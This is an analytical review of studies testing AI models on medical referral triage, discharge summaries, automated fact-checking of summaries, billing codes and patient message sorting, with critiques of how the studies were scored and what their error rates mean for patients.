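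Small changes of wording can also change the policy unintentionally. The rheumatologists' rule was to avoid "death or permanent damage", while the rule in the models' detailed prompt was to avoid "death or damage to a vital organ". Untreated rheumatoid arthritis can permanently destroy joints, which are not vital organs, so the second wording leaves out this damage. The examples partly correct the omission by listing rheumatoid arthritis with severe functional impairment as urgent, though that fits poorly with an instruction to ignore the social effects of illness.

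A written prompt has an advantage over a specialist's habits because people can read it and argue about it. Roberts published both prompts in full. If a clinic keeps its prompt private, neither patients nor the doctors who refer them can know that pain doesn't count. The clinic could also change the rule for the whole queue overnight with one edit, without their knowing.

*IyawoBench v2.0* handles the same kind of choice more openly. It gives all the models the same neutral instructions and sets the policy in the scoring, through three tables of penalties. In the table for health systems with plenty of referral capacity, the penalty for sending home a patient with an emergency is 50 points. The table for systems whose hospitals are nearly full shifts the emphasis to unnecessary urgent referrals, with a penalty of 8 points each. Readers can see which model suits which policy, and can object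 to the penalties.

### When "no" means "tell us more"

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* (Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) compared software with human gatekeepers in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. Gatekeepers there check each referral against state protocols and either authorise it or ask the family doctor for more information.

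The software was a neural network, not an LLM. The team trained it on about 36,000 past referrals to sort letters into those two groups. They kept it simple so that it could run on a public agency's limited computers, and did not test transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an LLM would do, but an LLM's errors would affect patients in the same way.

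The researchers tested the network on 1,750 referrals to five specialties. Two physicians reviewed each letter independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 572 letters were ready for authorisation and 1,178 needed more information.

| | Neural network | Gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.2% | 89.7% |
| Specificity | 80.1% | 34.0% |
| Accuracy | 71.6% | 52.2% |
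| Ready letters sent back | about 262 | about 59 |
| Incomplete letters authorised | about 234 | about 777 |

A "positive" here is a letter that the network or gatekeeper authorises at once, and a "negative" is one that prompts a request for more information. A false negative is therefore an unnecessary request to a family doctor who had already provided enough information, rather than a missed disease or a refusal. The patient has to wait for the doctor's answer.

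The network was more accurate than the gatekeepers mainly because most letters were incomplete and it sent most letters back. Asking for more information about every letter would have been 67.3% accurate, well above the gatekeepers and not far below the network. When Vergara and colleagues raised the network's confidence threshold for authorising a letter from 50% to 80%, its accuracy hardly changed (71.7%), but its sensitivity fell to 19.4%. Four out of five patients whose letters were ready would have had to wait for another exchange.

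Whether the network is better than the gatekeepers depends on how harmful that wait is. The network wrongly returned about 203 more letters and wrongly authorised about 543 fewer, so it is the better choice only if needlessly returning a letter is less than about 2.7 times as bad as authorising an incomplete one. That might be true for a patient with mild heartburn, but not for one with suspected cancer.

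The effect on patients also depends on who receives the letters that the network does not authorise. Vergara and colleagues suggest letting it authorise about 22,000 of the state's 72,000 monthly referrals immediately and leaving the rest to gatekeepers, who could still authorise the 262 ready letters. If the letters went straight back to family doctors, those doctors would have about 1,206 requests to answer, about a fifth of them unnecessary, compared with 460 from the gatekeepers. The study used only the first round of each exchange, so it did not measure how long patients waited.

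A randomised trial that began in November 2025, registered by Hospital de Clinicas de Porto Alegre as *Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, should measure some of this. Its main outcome is the share of referrals that get a final decision within six months. Sending a patient back to primary care without a specialist appointment counts as a final decision, so fast but wrongful refusals would improve the result. A secondary outcome, how long high-priority patients wait for an appointment, is a better guide to safety. According to the registration, the state authorises nearly 70% of referrals automatically because it has too few staff, so without the software nobody would read many patients' referral letters.

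A model could also look for the missing details in the patient's record instead of asking the family doctor. In *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model*, Hallinan, Leow and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 the requests for 608 real MRI scans in Singapore, with relevant extracts from each patient's record. One radiologist rated 20.4% of the original requests as short of clinical information, and another rated 4.1% that way. After the model added details from the records, the figures fell to 0.7% and zero. In seven of the original spine requests, for example, the referring doctor had not mentioned earlier spinal surgery.

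The researchers selected the extracts by hand, so the model did not have to search for those details. They also excluded 27 scans whose records were incomplete, including referrals from outside the hospital. Letters from family doctors are often outside referrals, so the method may perform worst on the referrals that clinics most need help with.

### Real letters and rare urgent cases

*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest LLM test on real letters, in which five systems sorted 3,831 referrals to a Portuguese eye department into 16 symptom groups. This task is closer to choosing a destination than an urgency level. Average accuracy was 68.7%, and rose to 73.4% when the researchers added 957 labelled examples to the prompt.

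Several systems were right on more than 90% of letters about diabetic eye screening or gradual loss of vision, which are both common. They did consistently badly on sudden loss of vision, which is rare and can be an emergency. This failure barely lowers overall accuracy because so few letters concern it. The researchers submitted all the letters in one very long prompt, which may have lowered accuracy. A clinic could easily avoid this problem by submitting them one at a time.

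Results for urgent scans look better. In *Evaluation of large language models with clinical guidance*, Clackett, Alsusa and colleagues (2026) asked three models to accept, prioritise or reject 120 requests for MRI scans of the lower back. All three identified every urgent request, and the best overall accuracy was 86%. But two trainee radiologists had invented the requests, and invented cases tend to state the warning signs clearly. Even if 40 of the 120 requests were urgent, a model that misses about one urgent request in 14 could still have identified them all by chance.

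Occupational health services, which assess whether people are fit for work, sort referrals by who should see the patient. In *OccuTriage*, Sahu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a system on 2,589 real cases from Heales Medical, a British provider that employs several of the researchers. Several copies of a small model each looked for one kind of problem, such as substance abuse or a safety risk at work. If any copy recommended a doctor, the patient saw a doctor rather than a nurse.

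With the better of two models, the system wrongly chose a nurse in 3.1% of all cases, compared with 9.0% for human experts. It wrongly chose a doctor about as often as the experts did (14.9% against 15.0% of all cases). If only a fifth of patients needed a doctor, the 3.1% rate would mean that the system sent about 16% of those patients to a nurse instead. The study had no urgency scale, so it doesn't show whether urgent cases reached anyone in time.

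Choosing a specialty is harder when the disease is rare. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to choose from a list of 30 specialties for 629 cases drawn from published reports and research databases. Many cases had more than one acceptable answer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 71.4%. The worst model scored 43.8%, slightly less than it would have scored by answering "neurology" every time. On 78 of the cases, the models averaged 59.8%, three nurses 49.1%, and three computer science graduates with no medical training 45.7%. Claude almost always gave the same answer when a case was repeated, so running it again would rarely reveal a wrong choice.

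Published error rates also need checking against one another. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 invented referrals for problems of the eyelids, tear ducts and eye sockets. It reports that the models rated 51% to 74% of referrals too urgent and only 2% to 8% not urgent enough, which it calls a conservative approach. But the percentages in its separate analysis of urgent referrals imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro classed 34 of 71 urgent referrals as non-urgent, which is impossible if it under-triaged only two of the 100. The labels for over-triage and under-triage may be reversed, in which case the models mostly made the more dangerous error of rating referrals not urgent enough.

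### What a score means when specialists disagree

In Roberts's study, pairs of rheumatologists put the same letter in the same category 68.3% of the time, and all four agreed on only half the letters. A model that matches 18 of 20 letters isn't necessarily better than a rheumatologist, because the models' answers were compared with a consensus that accepted two categories for eight of the letters. A rheumatologist marked that way would also score above 68.3%. A fair comparison would mark each rheumatologist against the other three by the same rules, which other researchers could do because Roberts has published the individual ratings.

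Disagreement between specialists also limits how high a good model can score. Suppose every letter has one right category and each specialist independently picks it 82% of the time. Two specialists would then agree on roughly two-thirds of letters. A model that was always right would match any one specialist only 82% of the time, so a model that scored 95% against that specialist would have learned some of the specialist's mistakes.

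One response is to aim for a model that disagrees with specialists no more than they disagree with one another. This is a reasonable standard for software that takes over a routine task, and it can expose serious errors even when the correct category is uncertain. Two rheumatologists were no more than one category apart in 98.3% of comparisons, so a model that puts a letter two categories too low has made an error that specialists rarely make, whichever of them is right.

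But specialists who read the same letter can make the same mistake. Roberts cites an earlier study in which rheumatologists changed the urgency of almost half of referrals after seeing the patient. They had given about one in six truly urgent patients too low a priority, and a model that matched their ratings perfectly would have made the same errors.

A model can also be judged against the patient's final diagnosis. van Zanten, Boel and colleagues did this in *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope* (2025), using 55 real letters about patients who had fainted. GPT-4o and 18 clinicians suggested diagnoses from each letter, and a committee decided on the final diagnosis after 18 months of follow-up. One patient dropped out. GPT-4o's list included the final diagnosis in 75.9% of cases, compared with 48.6% for physicians, but it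 suggested about four diagnoses per letter, while they suggested one or two. With a penalty for each wrong suggestion, the physicians scored higher.

The most dangerous cases were the four in which the heart had caused the faint. GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was a harmless reflex faint in three of them. Van Zanten and colleagues conclude that the physicians were more accurate, but the physicians gave a heart problem as their only diagnosis in just a third of their readings of these letters. Four patients are too few to distinguish GPT-4o's 25% from the physicians' 33%.

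Outcome data are also incomplete. After 18 months, the committee still could not explain 13 of the 54 faints. A clinic learns little about the patients it rejects unless someone follows them up, so a fair test would have to trace a sample of rejected and returned referrals as well as accepted ones.

Following patients up also does not establish which outcomes should count. If the man with hip osteoarthritis waits a year without permanent damage, his "routine" category was correct under Roberts's rule, but the wait would be evidence of under-triage under a rule that gave weight to pain or lost work.

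## Blinded review of AI-written discharge documents

A triage level or referral category is right or wrong, or at least within an acceptable range, but a discharge summary has no single correct version. Two good doctors would describe the same hospital stay in different words and leave out different details. Researchers therefore compare a physician's summary of a stay with a model's by asking other doctors to judge both without knowing who wrote which.

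In studies from San Francisco and the Netherlands, the models' summaries scored about as well overall as the physicians' but left out more. A larger study in London found the model's summaries better and safer.

### How a blinded review works

The model gets the notes that staff wrote during the stay, but not the physician's discharge summary. Reviewers rate the summaries on qualities such as completeness and clarity. In the stricter studies, they also compare each summary with the notes, mark every omission, inaccuracy and hallucination, and grade each error for potential harm.

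The choice of reference affects whether the model or the physician looks better. If reviewers marked the model against the physician's summary, the physician could never be marked wrong. Marking both against the notes is fairer, but a true statement can then count as a hallucination if the physician learnt it at the bedside and nobody wrote it down.

Each summary needs at least two reviewers, because one person will miss some errors, and the study should report how often the reviewers agree. High agreement is easy to reach when errors are rare. In the emergency-visit study by Williams and colleagues, reviewers initially agreed on 92% to 96% of judgements. But most sections of most summaries contained no error, so two reviewers could have agreed almost as often without ever flagging the same mistake.

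### One hundred hospital stays in San Francisco

The most detailed comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which covers 100 stays at UCSF between 2019 and 2022. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary, which describes the patient's illness and treatment. The 22 reviewers were 14 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating inpatients) and eight primary care and nursing facility doctors, the kind who receive such summaries.

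Two hospitalists checked each pair of narratives for errors against the full notes, and another reviewer merged their lists. Marking errors consistently is hard even for senior doctors. Eight of the reviewers needed more training after two practice cases before they could start.

| Average | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
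| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |

The differences in hallucinations, harm per error and overall quality were not statistically significant, but the others were. Reviewers showed no significant preference for either author's narratives.

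The model made more errors than the physicians, and omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the difference. Hallucinations were no more common in the model's documents than in the physicians', though some of the statements counted as physician hallucinations may have been true but missing from the notes.

The model's typical error was no more harmful than a physician's, but the model made more errors, and reviewers judged its narratives more harmful overall. The average harm scores for both sets of narratives were still below 1, the score for distress or inconvenience. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more, which means potential for permanent harm. Ten of these 11 errors were omissions.

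### Why more errors did not lower the quality score

An overall quality score combines several things that readers want. The model wrote more concisely than the physicians, which lowered its score for comprehensiveness but raised its scores on other measures. Doctors in nursing facilities valued concision most, rating the model 4.18 for it and the physicians 3.62. A doctor who has to read about a dozen new patients may accept a missing detail in exchange for a clear account.

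Half of the quality ratings also came from doctors who were not asked to look for errors. Someone who has not compared a narrative with the notes can mistake an omission for good editing. The hospitalists did know about the errors, but the model made only about one more per narrative than the physicians, and most were minor.

The physicians may have been slightly better than the model, even though the difference wasn't significant. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval from 0.25 points in the physicians' favour to 0.05 points in the model's, so a large gap is unlikely.

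The study was also limited to fairly simple stays. Each lasted three to six days under a single service, and only 6,189 of the 145,501 stays in the hospital's database met the inclusion criteria. A patient who spends five weeks under four teams generates far more notes, so the summary is harder to write and there are more chances to leave something out. The blinding was also imperfect, because physicians used more abbreviations, which may have let reviewers guess who wrote each summary.

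### Where errors cluster

The earlier emergency-visit study by Williams and colleagues shows which parts of a document need the most checking. It compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5:

| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |

GPT-4 was much more accurate than the older model but left out relevant facts almost as often. Its omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of summaries lacked a relevant finding, and in the history of the complaint (10%). One summary did not mention staff's concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol).

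Hallucinations and inaccuracies were concentrated in the plan, the section the next doctor is most likely to act on. GPT-4 invented details of specialist follow-up 11 times. If the plan falsely says that a neurologist will see the patient, the family doctor has no reason to make a referral, and the patient may not get an appointment.

The later inpatient study tested only the narrative, so its low hallucination rate is weak evidence about how a model would handle a separate plan. Early results for other documents also favoured physicians. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher on every clinical measure, including patient safety (4.50 against 4.06 out of 5).

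### Trust in 292 Dutch summaries

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments of a university hospital in Groningen. GPT-4o wrote its summaries inside the hospital's record software, and nobody edited them. Two of eight clinicians rated each pair for completeness, correctness and conciseness, with a maximum total of 15.

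The model's summaries and the physicians' summaries had the same median total score, 14. As in San Francisco, the model's were less complete and more concise. They averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians'.

The medians were equal, but reviewers distrusted more of the model's summaries than the physicians'. At least one reviewer said they would not trust 43 of the model's summaries (14.7%) in routine care, compared with 13 of the physicians' (4.5%). Both reviewers rejected nine of the model's and none of the physicians'. Mehri and colleagues suggest that clinicians may recognise a model's style and trust it less, even when they aren't told who wrote the summary. That could explain part of the gap, but some of the model's summaries also had serious faults. Twenty scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and ten of those left out the course of the patient's illness.

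Reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they did not have the patients' records. They could notice statements that were implausible or conflicted with the other summary, but they could not confirm that plausible ones were true. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also usually read summaries without the hospital record. The test is therefore a realistic measure of whether doctors would trust the summaries, but not of whether the summaries are accurate.

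### Two studies at Imperial College London

Researchers at Imperial College London began with a small test that had no physician-written summaries for comparison. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) used 43 hospital stays to develop instructions for GPT-4 and kept nine for testing. Doctors would have signed three of the nine summaries as they were and five after minor changes, but they refused to sign one. With so few cases, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

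In three of the nine cases, the notes were incomplete, so the reviewer needed information from the team that had treated the patient. A better model would not solve this problem, because staff often fail to record a phone call with a specialist or whether someone completed a task, and the model then has to guess what still needs doing.

A larger blinded study used 1,294 stays and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, half of the stays had a summary by the model and half had the clinician's original, so reviewers did not compare two versions of the same stay. The 12 reviewers were doctors who routinely write such summaries. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, also reports how many summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information:

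| | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to sign with minor or no changes | 92% | 70% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

These results contradict those from San Francisco, where reviewers judged the physicians' narratives less harmful. The quality of the human summaries probably explains part of the difference. Reviewers found potentially harmful problems in about half of the London clinicians' plans, which were written during a working day, so the model had a low standard to beat. The model's instructions may also have helped, because clinicians worked on them and could specify what a colleague would look for.

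The comparison is useful to a hospital whose summaries are poor, because it shows what a model's draft might replace. It is weaker evidence that a model can summarise better than a doctor who has enough time.

A doctor's willingness to sign a summary is also a poor measure of its safety. Only 8% of the model's summaries needed more than minor changes, yet 26.8% of its plans scored 3 or more for harm. So nearly a fifth of its summaries must have been potentially harmful but ready to sign with minor changes at most. Adding a missing dose is a minor change that could prevent serious harm, but only if the doctor notices that the dose is missing.

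All these studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates they report may not apply to current models, but the weaknesses in their designs would affect a test of any model.

### Medication errors

None of the comparisons above tested a complete medication list. The San Francisco and Groningen studies covered the account of the hospital stay, and the London studies covered that account and the plan. The Groningen researchers checked only the 20 least complete of their 292 summaries for missing content. Five of those lacked medication details, and the total across all 292 could be higher.

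Deschepper examined medication separately in GPT-4o's summaries of discharge letters. Clinicians rated 67.8% of the medication items correct, the lowest share for any section. They found missing information in 18.1% of the items and hallucinations in 7.8%, compared with a hallucination rate of 3.1% across all sections.

Most of these hallucinations were about whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed, rather than which drug it was. In one case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the model described it as "unchanged". Reviewers disagreed on whether this was a hallucination. Unclear instructions to the model, such as "show temporary medication", added to the disagreement.

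An error about vitamin D will rarely hurt anyone, but the same error about apixaban could be fatal for the woman with a bleeding ulcer in the earlier example. GPT-4 made a similar error in three cases in the emergency-visit study, where it invented a plan to continue medicines as prescribed.

Readers can't easily spot these errors, because a familiar drug marked "unchanged" looks routine, while an unfamiliar name may prompt a question. Deschepper recommends that a person verify every medication summary and that software check for missing or inconsistent drugs.

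### Documents written for patients

A patient's take-home sheet has to be short and plain, which adds pressure to leave things out. Suppose a doctor wants a man with a plaster cast to return at once if his fingers turn pale, cold or numb, because swelling may be cutting off their blood supply, and a model simplifies this to "come back if the pain gets worse". The new instruction is easier to read, but the man may stay at home with numb fingers because they don't hurt.

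Common readability formulas would not detect this mistake. They measure the length of words and sentences, so deleting a complicated warning can improve the score. Mehri and colleagues cite a study in which Zaretsky and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite discharge summaries for patients. The new versions were easier to read but often omitted information and occasionally contained hallucinations.

Simplifying a note also means spelling out its abbreviations, which can introduce errors. Carenzo and colleagues note that "PT" can stand for physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a measure of how fast blood clots) or simply "patient". If a model chooses the wrong meaning, the reader sees an ordinary phrase and cannot tell that the original was ambiguous.

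*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that were either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a model and checked by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had model-drafted documents. Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations.

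The model's drafts had no clear effect on how well families understood the child's visit. The difference between the two groups was −0.01 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.10). Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final records for physicians, but with 58 records from the model's group, the true rate in that group could still be as high as about 5%.

*Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (Cheng, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The two results may be compatible, because a model has more room to help when it replaces a technical summary than when it replaces a template already designed for families. Patients who understand the text can still be harmed by what it omits. The man with the cast could answer every question about his simplified sheet correctly and still not know that numb fingers are an emergency.

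One safeguard is to have fixed rules add standard patient advice after the model drafts the note, so the model can't drop or reword it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a Korean system that does this. The rules work for common problems such as head injuries, but they can't supply a warning that applies only to one patient's unusual combination of illnesses.

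### Checking each statement against the record

Expert review is too slow to use on every document. A second model can do part of the work by comparing each statement in a summary with the patient's record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. A model splits the summary into statements, either whole sentences or smaller claims that each contain one fact.
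2. It splits the patient's earlier notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database.
3. For each statement in the summary, the system retrieves the most relevant facts from the database, up to 50 in the best version.
4. A model labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's breathing tube. According to the nurses' notes, staff had inserted it for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported" and gave the real reason. A doctor reading the summary would probably have accepted the false reason, because the patient did have septic shock.

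Splitting the text into claims can itself introduce errors. One summary listed several tests that together had ruled out several conditions. The model extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't show. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, treat splitting as a core part of automated checking and provide a dataset for evaluating it.

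Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, and a majority vote or further discussion settled the correct label. For summaries written by a model, the agreement rates were:

| | VeriFact with the settled label | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
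| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the comparison favours VeriFact because it measures VeriFact's agreement with the settled label but clinicians' agreement with one another. Each clinician would also agree with the settled label more often than with another clinician. Scoring against a consensus favoured the models in Roberts's rheumatology test in the same way.

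The high agreement figures also come mostly from true statements, which are easy to agree on. When at least one clinician labelled a single claim "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, so 34% is about what we would expect if the clinicians nearly always split that way. They rarely agreed unanimously that a claim was unsupported, so the reference standard is weakest for the errors that a checker is supposed to find.

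Agreement was lower for physician-written summaries, at about 79% even after the researchers combined the two negative labels. Physicians knew things that were not in the available notes, and VeriFact can't confirm those. If a doctor corrected a model's draft from memory, VeriFact might flag the correction as an error for the same reason.

VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including old notes that later ones correct. This is a particular problem for medication. If the summary for the woman with the bleeding ulcer listed apixaban as a current drug, VeriFact could find an admission note that supports it and a later note that contradicts it, and would have to work out which was more recent. Changing how VeriFact ordered and dated the facts made little difference to its results, which Chung and colleagues interpret as a sign that the judging model was insensitive to time.

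### Why omissions are harder to find

A checker finds hallucinations by looking in the record for support for each statement in a summary. A short summary may contain only 30 statements, and it is fairly clear whether the record supports each one. An omission leaves no statement to check, so if the woman's summary didn't mention apixaban, every sentence in it could still be true and VeriFact would report no problem. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not address omissions.

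Running the check in reverse, by looking in the summary for every fact from the record, would produce far too many warnings. The checker would have to judge which missing facts matter, and even doctors disagree about that.

Researchers can make the task manageable by deciding in advance what a summary must contain. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, an early test in Irish intensive care, specialists judged summaries against a predefined list of important events. GPT-4's summaries included 41.5% of the events on average, ChatGPT's 19.2% and Llama 2's 16.5%. The test covered only six stays and used models that are now old, but its method measures omissions directly.

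Software could apply the same method to items hospitals already record in structured form. For example, it could require the summary to list every drug stopped during the stay and every test result still pending. This would catch the missing apixaban if someone had recorded the change in the prescribing system, but not if the instruction existed only in a doctor's free-text note.

Another option is to train models to copy clinicians' overall judgements. For *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026), researchers trained models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, then applied them to 107,000 summaries. On summaries held back for testing, the models identified "perfect" content with F1-scores of 87% to 95%. A hospital could use such grades to see whether its summaries are improving. But if the clinicians missed omissions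 when grading, the models may miss them too.

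## Patient messages, billing codes and other administrative work

A doctor has to sign a discharge summary before it leaves the hospital. Appointment requests, billing codes and letters to insurers usually get less scrutiny because staff treat them as clerical, but some involve a clinical decision.

### How clerical work becomes clinical

A booking request can contain an urgent symptom, like the prescription request that mentioned dizziness. Suppose a man uses his hospital's patient portal, a website for messaging staff, to ask for a later appointment, and mentions that walking from the car park now gives him chest pain. Software that sorts messages by purpose could just offer him a date in three weeks.

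A wrong billing code can also stay in the patient's record after billing is finished, as the wrong diabetes code did in the earlier example. A heart attack that doctors had ruled out could end up on the problem list, where future doctors look for the patient's history.

Errors in letters to insurers can delay treatment. Many insurers pay for an expensive drug only if they have authorised it in advance. Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis needs such a drug because a cheaper one damaged her liver. If a model drafts the request and leaves out the liver damage, the insurer may refuse, and her joints may get worse while her doctor appeals.

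### How little of this work researchers have tested

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a 2025 review in *JAMA*, covers 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Of these, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions, and 19.5% tested diagnosis. Only one study (0.2%) tested models on billing codes, and one tested them on writing prescriptions. 5% used data from real patient care.

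*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests developed mainly at Stanford, covers a wider range of work. Twenty-nine clinicians helped to sort 121 medical tasks into five categories. The administrative category includes scheduling and billing, but also evaluating hospital admissions, where a wrong decision can be fatal.

The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), reports results for nine models on 37 tests. Five of the tests are administrative:

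| Test | Task | Range of scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicReferral | Answer questions about referrals to one clinic | 0.78–0.91 |
| HospiceReferral | Identify patients to refer to hospice care | 0.60–0.78 |
| CDI-QA | Answer questions that verify clinical documentation | 0.47–0.60 |
| ENT-Referral | Identify patients to refer to an ear, nose and throat specialist | 0.36–0.61 |
| MIMIC-IV Billing Code | Assign diagnosis codes to a clinical note | 0.19–0.35 |

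The models averaged between 0.53 and 0.63 on these five tests, the lowest range of any category, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes. This gap doesn't show that models are worse at administration, because the scoring methods differ too much. Three models rated each note for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and their clarity ratings averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, which raised the scores of even incomplete notes. Administrative answers had to match the expected answer exactly, so a nearly correct code scored zero.

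Scores also differ widely between tasks, so a hospital that wants help with referral questions or billing can learn little from the average of 0.6. None of the 37 tests covers writing letters to insurers or sorting patients' messages by urgency, although the list of 121 tasks includes message triage.

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025. Results on BRIDGE, a newer test that uses text from health records and consultations, suggest that the wider problem has persisted. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models can score about 92 on medical exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE.

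### Sorting messages by urgency

The test by Zhou and Li more closely resembles sorting an inbox. It used 300 messages from a website where patients ask doctors questions. The models had to choose among self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Zhou and Li searched for phrases such as "can't breathe" to find more emergencies, so the set has a larger share of urgent messages than an ordinary inbox.

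The four leading models, each with its best prompt, performed as follows. The accuracy figures come from combining the paper's comparisons between pairs of models.

| Model | Emergencies recognised (of 26) | Urgent or emergency messages given one of the top two levels (of 63) | Accuracy, all 300 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 55 | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 62 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 59 | 48% |
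| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 55 | 51% |

Marking every message "self-care" would have been 48% accurate, about the same as these models, but would have missed all 63 urgent and emergency messages. The models were much better at flagging that something was wrong than at assigning the exact urgency level.

GPT-4o-mini, the least accurate of the four models, also rated the smallest share of messages too low, at 5.3%. It rated about 54% too urgent, or roughly ten for every one rated too low. The instructions to choose the higher-risk level when unsure encouraged this overrating. In a clinic, such a model would rarely classify a sick patient's message as routine, but nurses would have to search for the urgent messages among many that were not urgent.

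Some of the apparent over-triage may be sound judgement, because no clinician set the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the labels, and two researchers reviewed them and changed 38%. One message they gave the models as a clear example of "review within 24 to 48 hours" came from a patient with three previous heart attacks who became breathless and tight-chested when lying down. Many doctors would send this patient to an emergency department, but a model that did the same with a similar test message could be marked as over-triaging.

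The most promising result was for messages that need no reply from a clinician. When two models agreed on "self-care", they were right 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the pair. The most reliable pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, agreed on "self-care" for 47 of the 300 messages and was wrong about one. Using this pair would leave nurses with about a sixth fewer messages to handle, although nearly half of the messages needed only self-care. The models were small and cheap, and larger ones might do better.

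### Replies that a model drafts

A model can also draft the reply. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested this in 2023 with 100 invented questions from cancer patients. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. GPT-4 also drafted the replies, and six radiation oncologists gave these drafts 156 ratings in total.

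In 11 of the 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctor judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Two doctors rated each of 56 drafts and one doctor rated each of the other 44, so the 11 ratings could concern anywhere from six to 11 drafts. The article gives no such figures for replies the doctors wrote themselves.

Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts were less likely to tell patients to come in and more likely to offer education, self-care advice and a plan in case things got worse. Models gave similar "if it gets worse" advice in the free-text triage tests. A patient who needs to come in today may not find that instruction among several paragraphs of sensible information.

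The drafts averaged 169 words, compared with 34 for the doctors' own replies. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. Reading a 169-word draft takes about that long, before the doctor has checked anything in the patient's record. In 77% of ratings, the oncologists still said that the draft made them more efficient. Their edited replies stayed close to the drafts in content, so it is unclear how many errors doctors would catch in practice.

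Doctors also find fault with replies written by their colleagues. In a study at NYU Langone Health, 16 primary care doctors judged replies to real patients' messages. They considered 69% of the model's drafts and 65% of the staff's replies usable, a difference that chance could explain. The model's drafts scored higher for communication style and about the same for information, but their language was more complex, which is a drawback for patients who struggle to read English. A reply that the doctors said they would use could still leave out something important.

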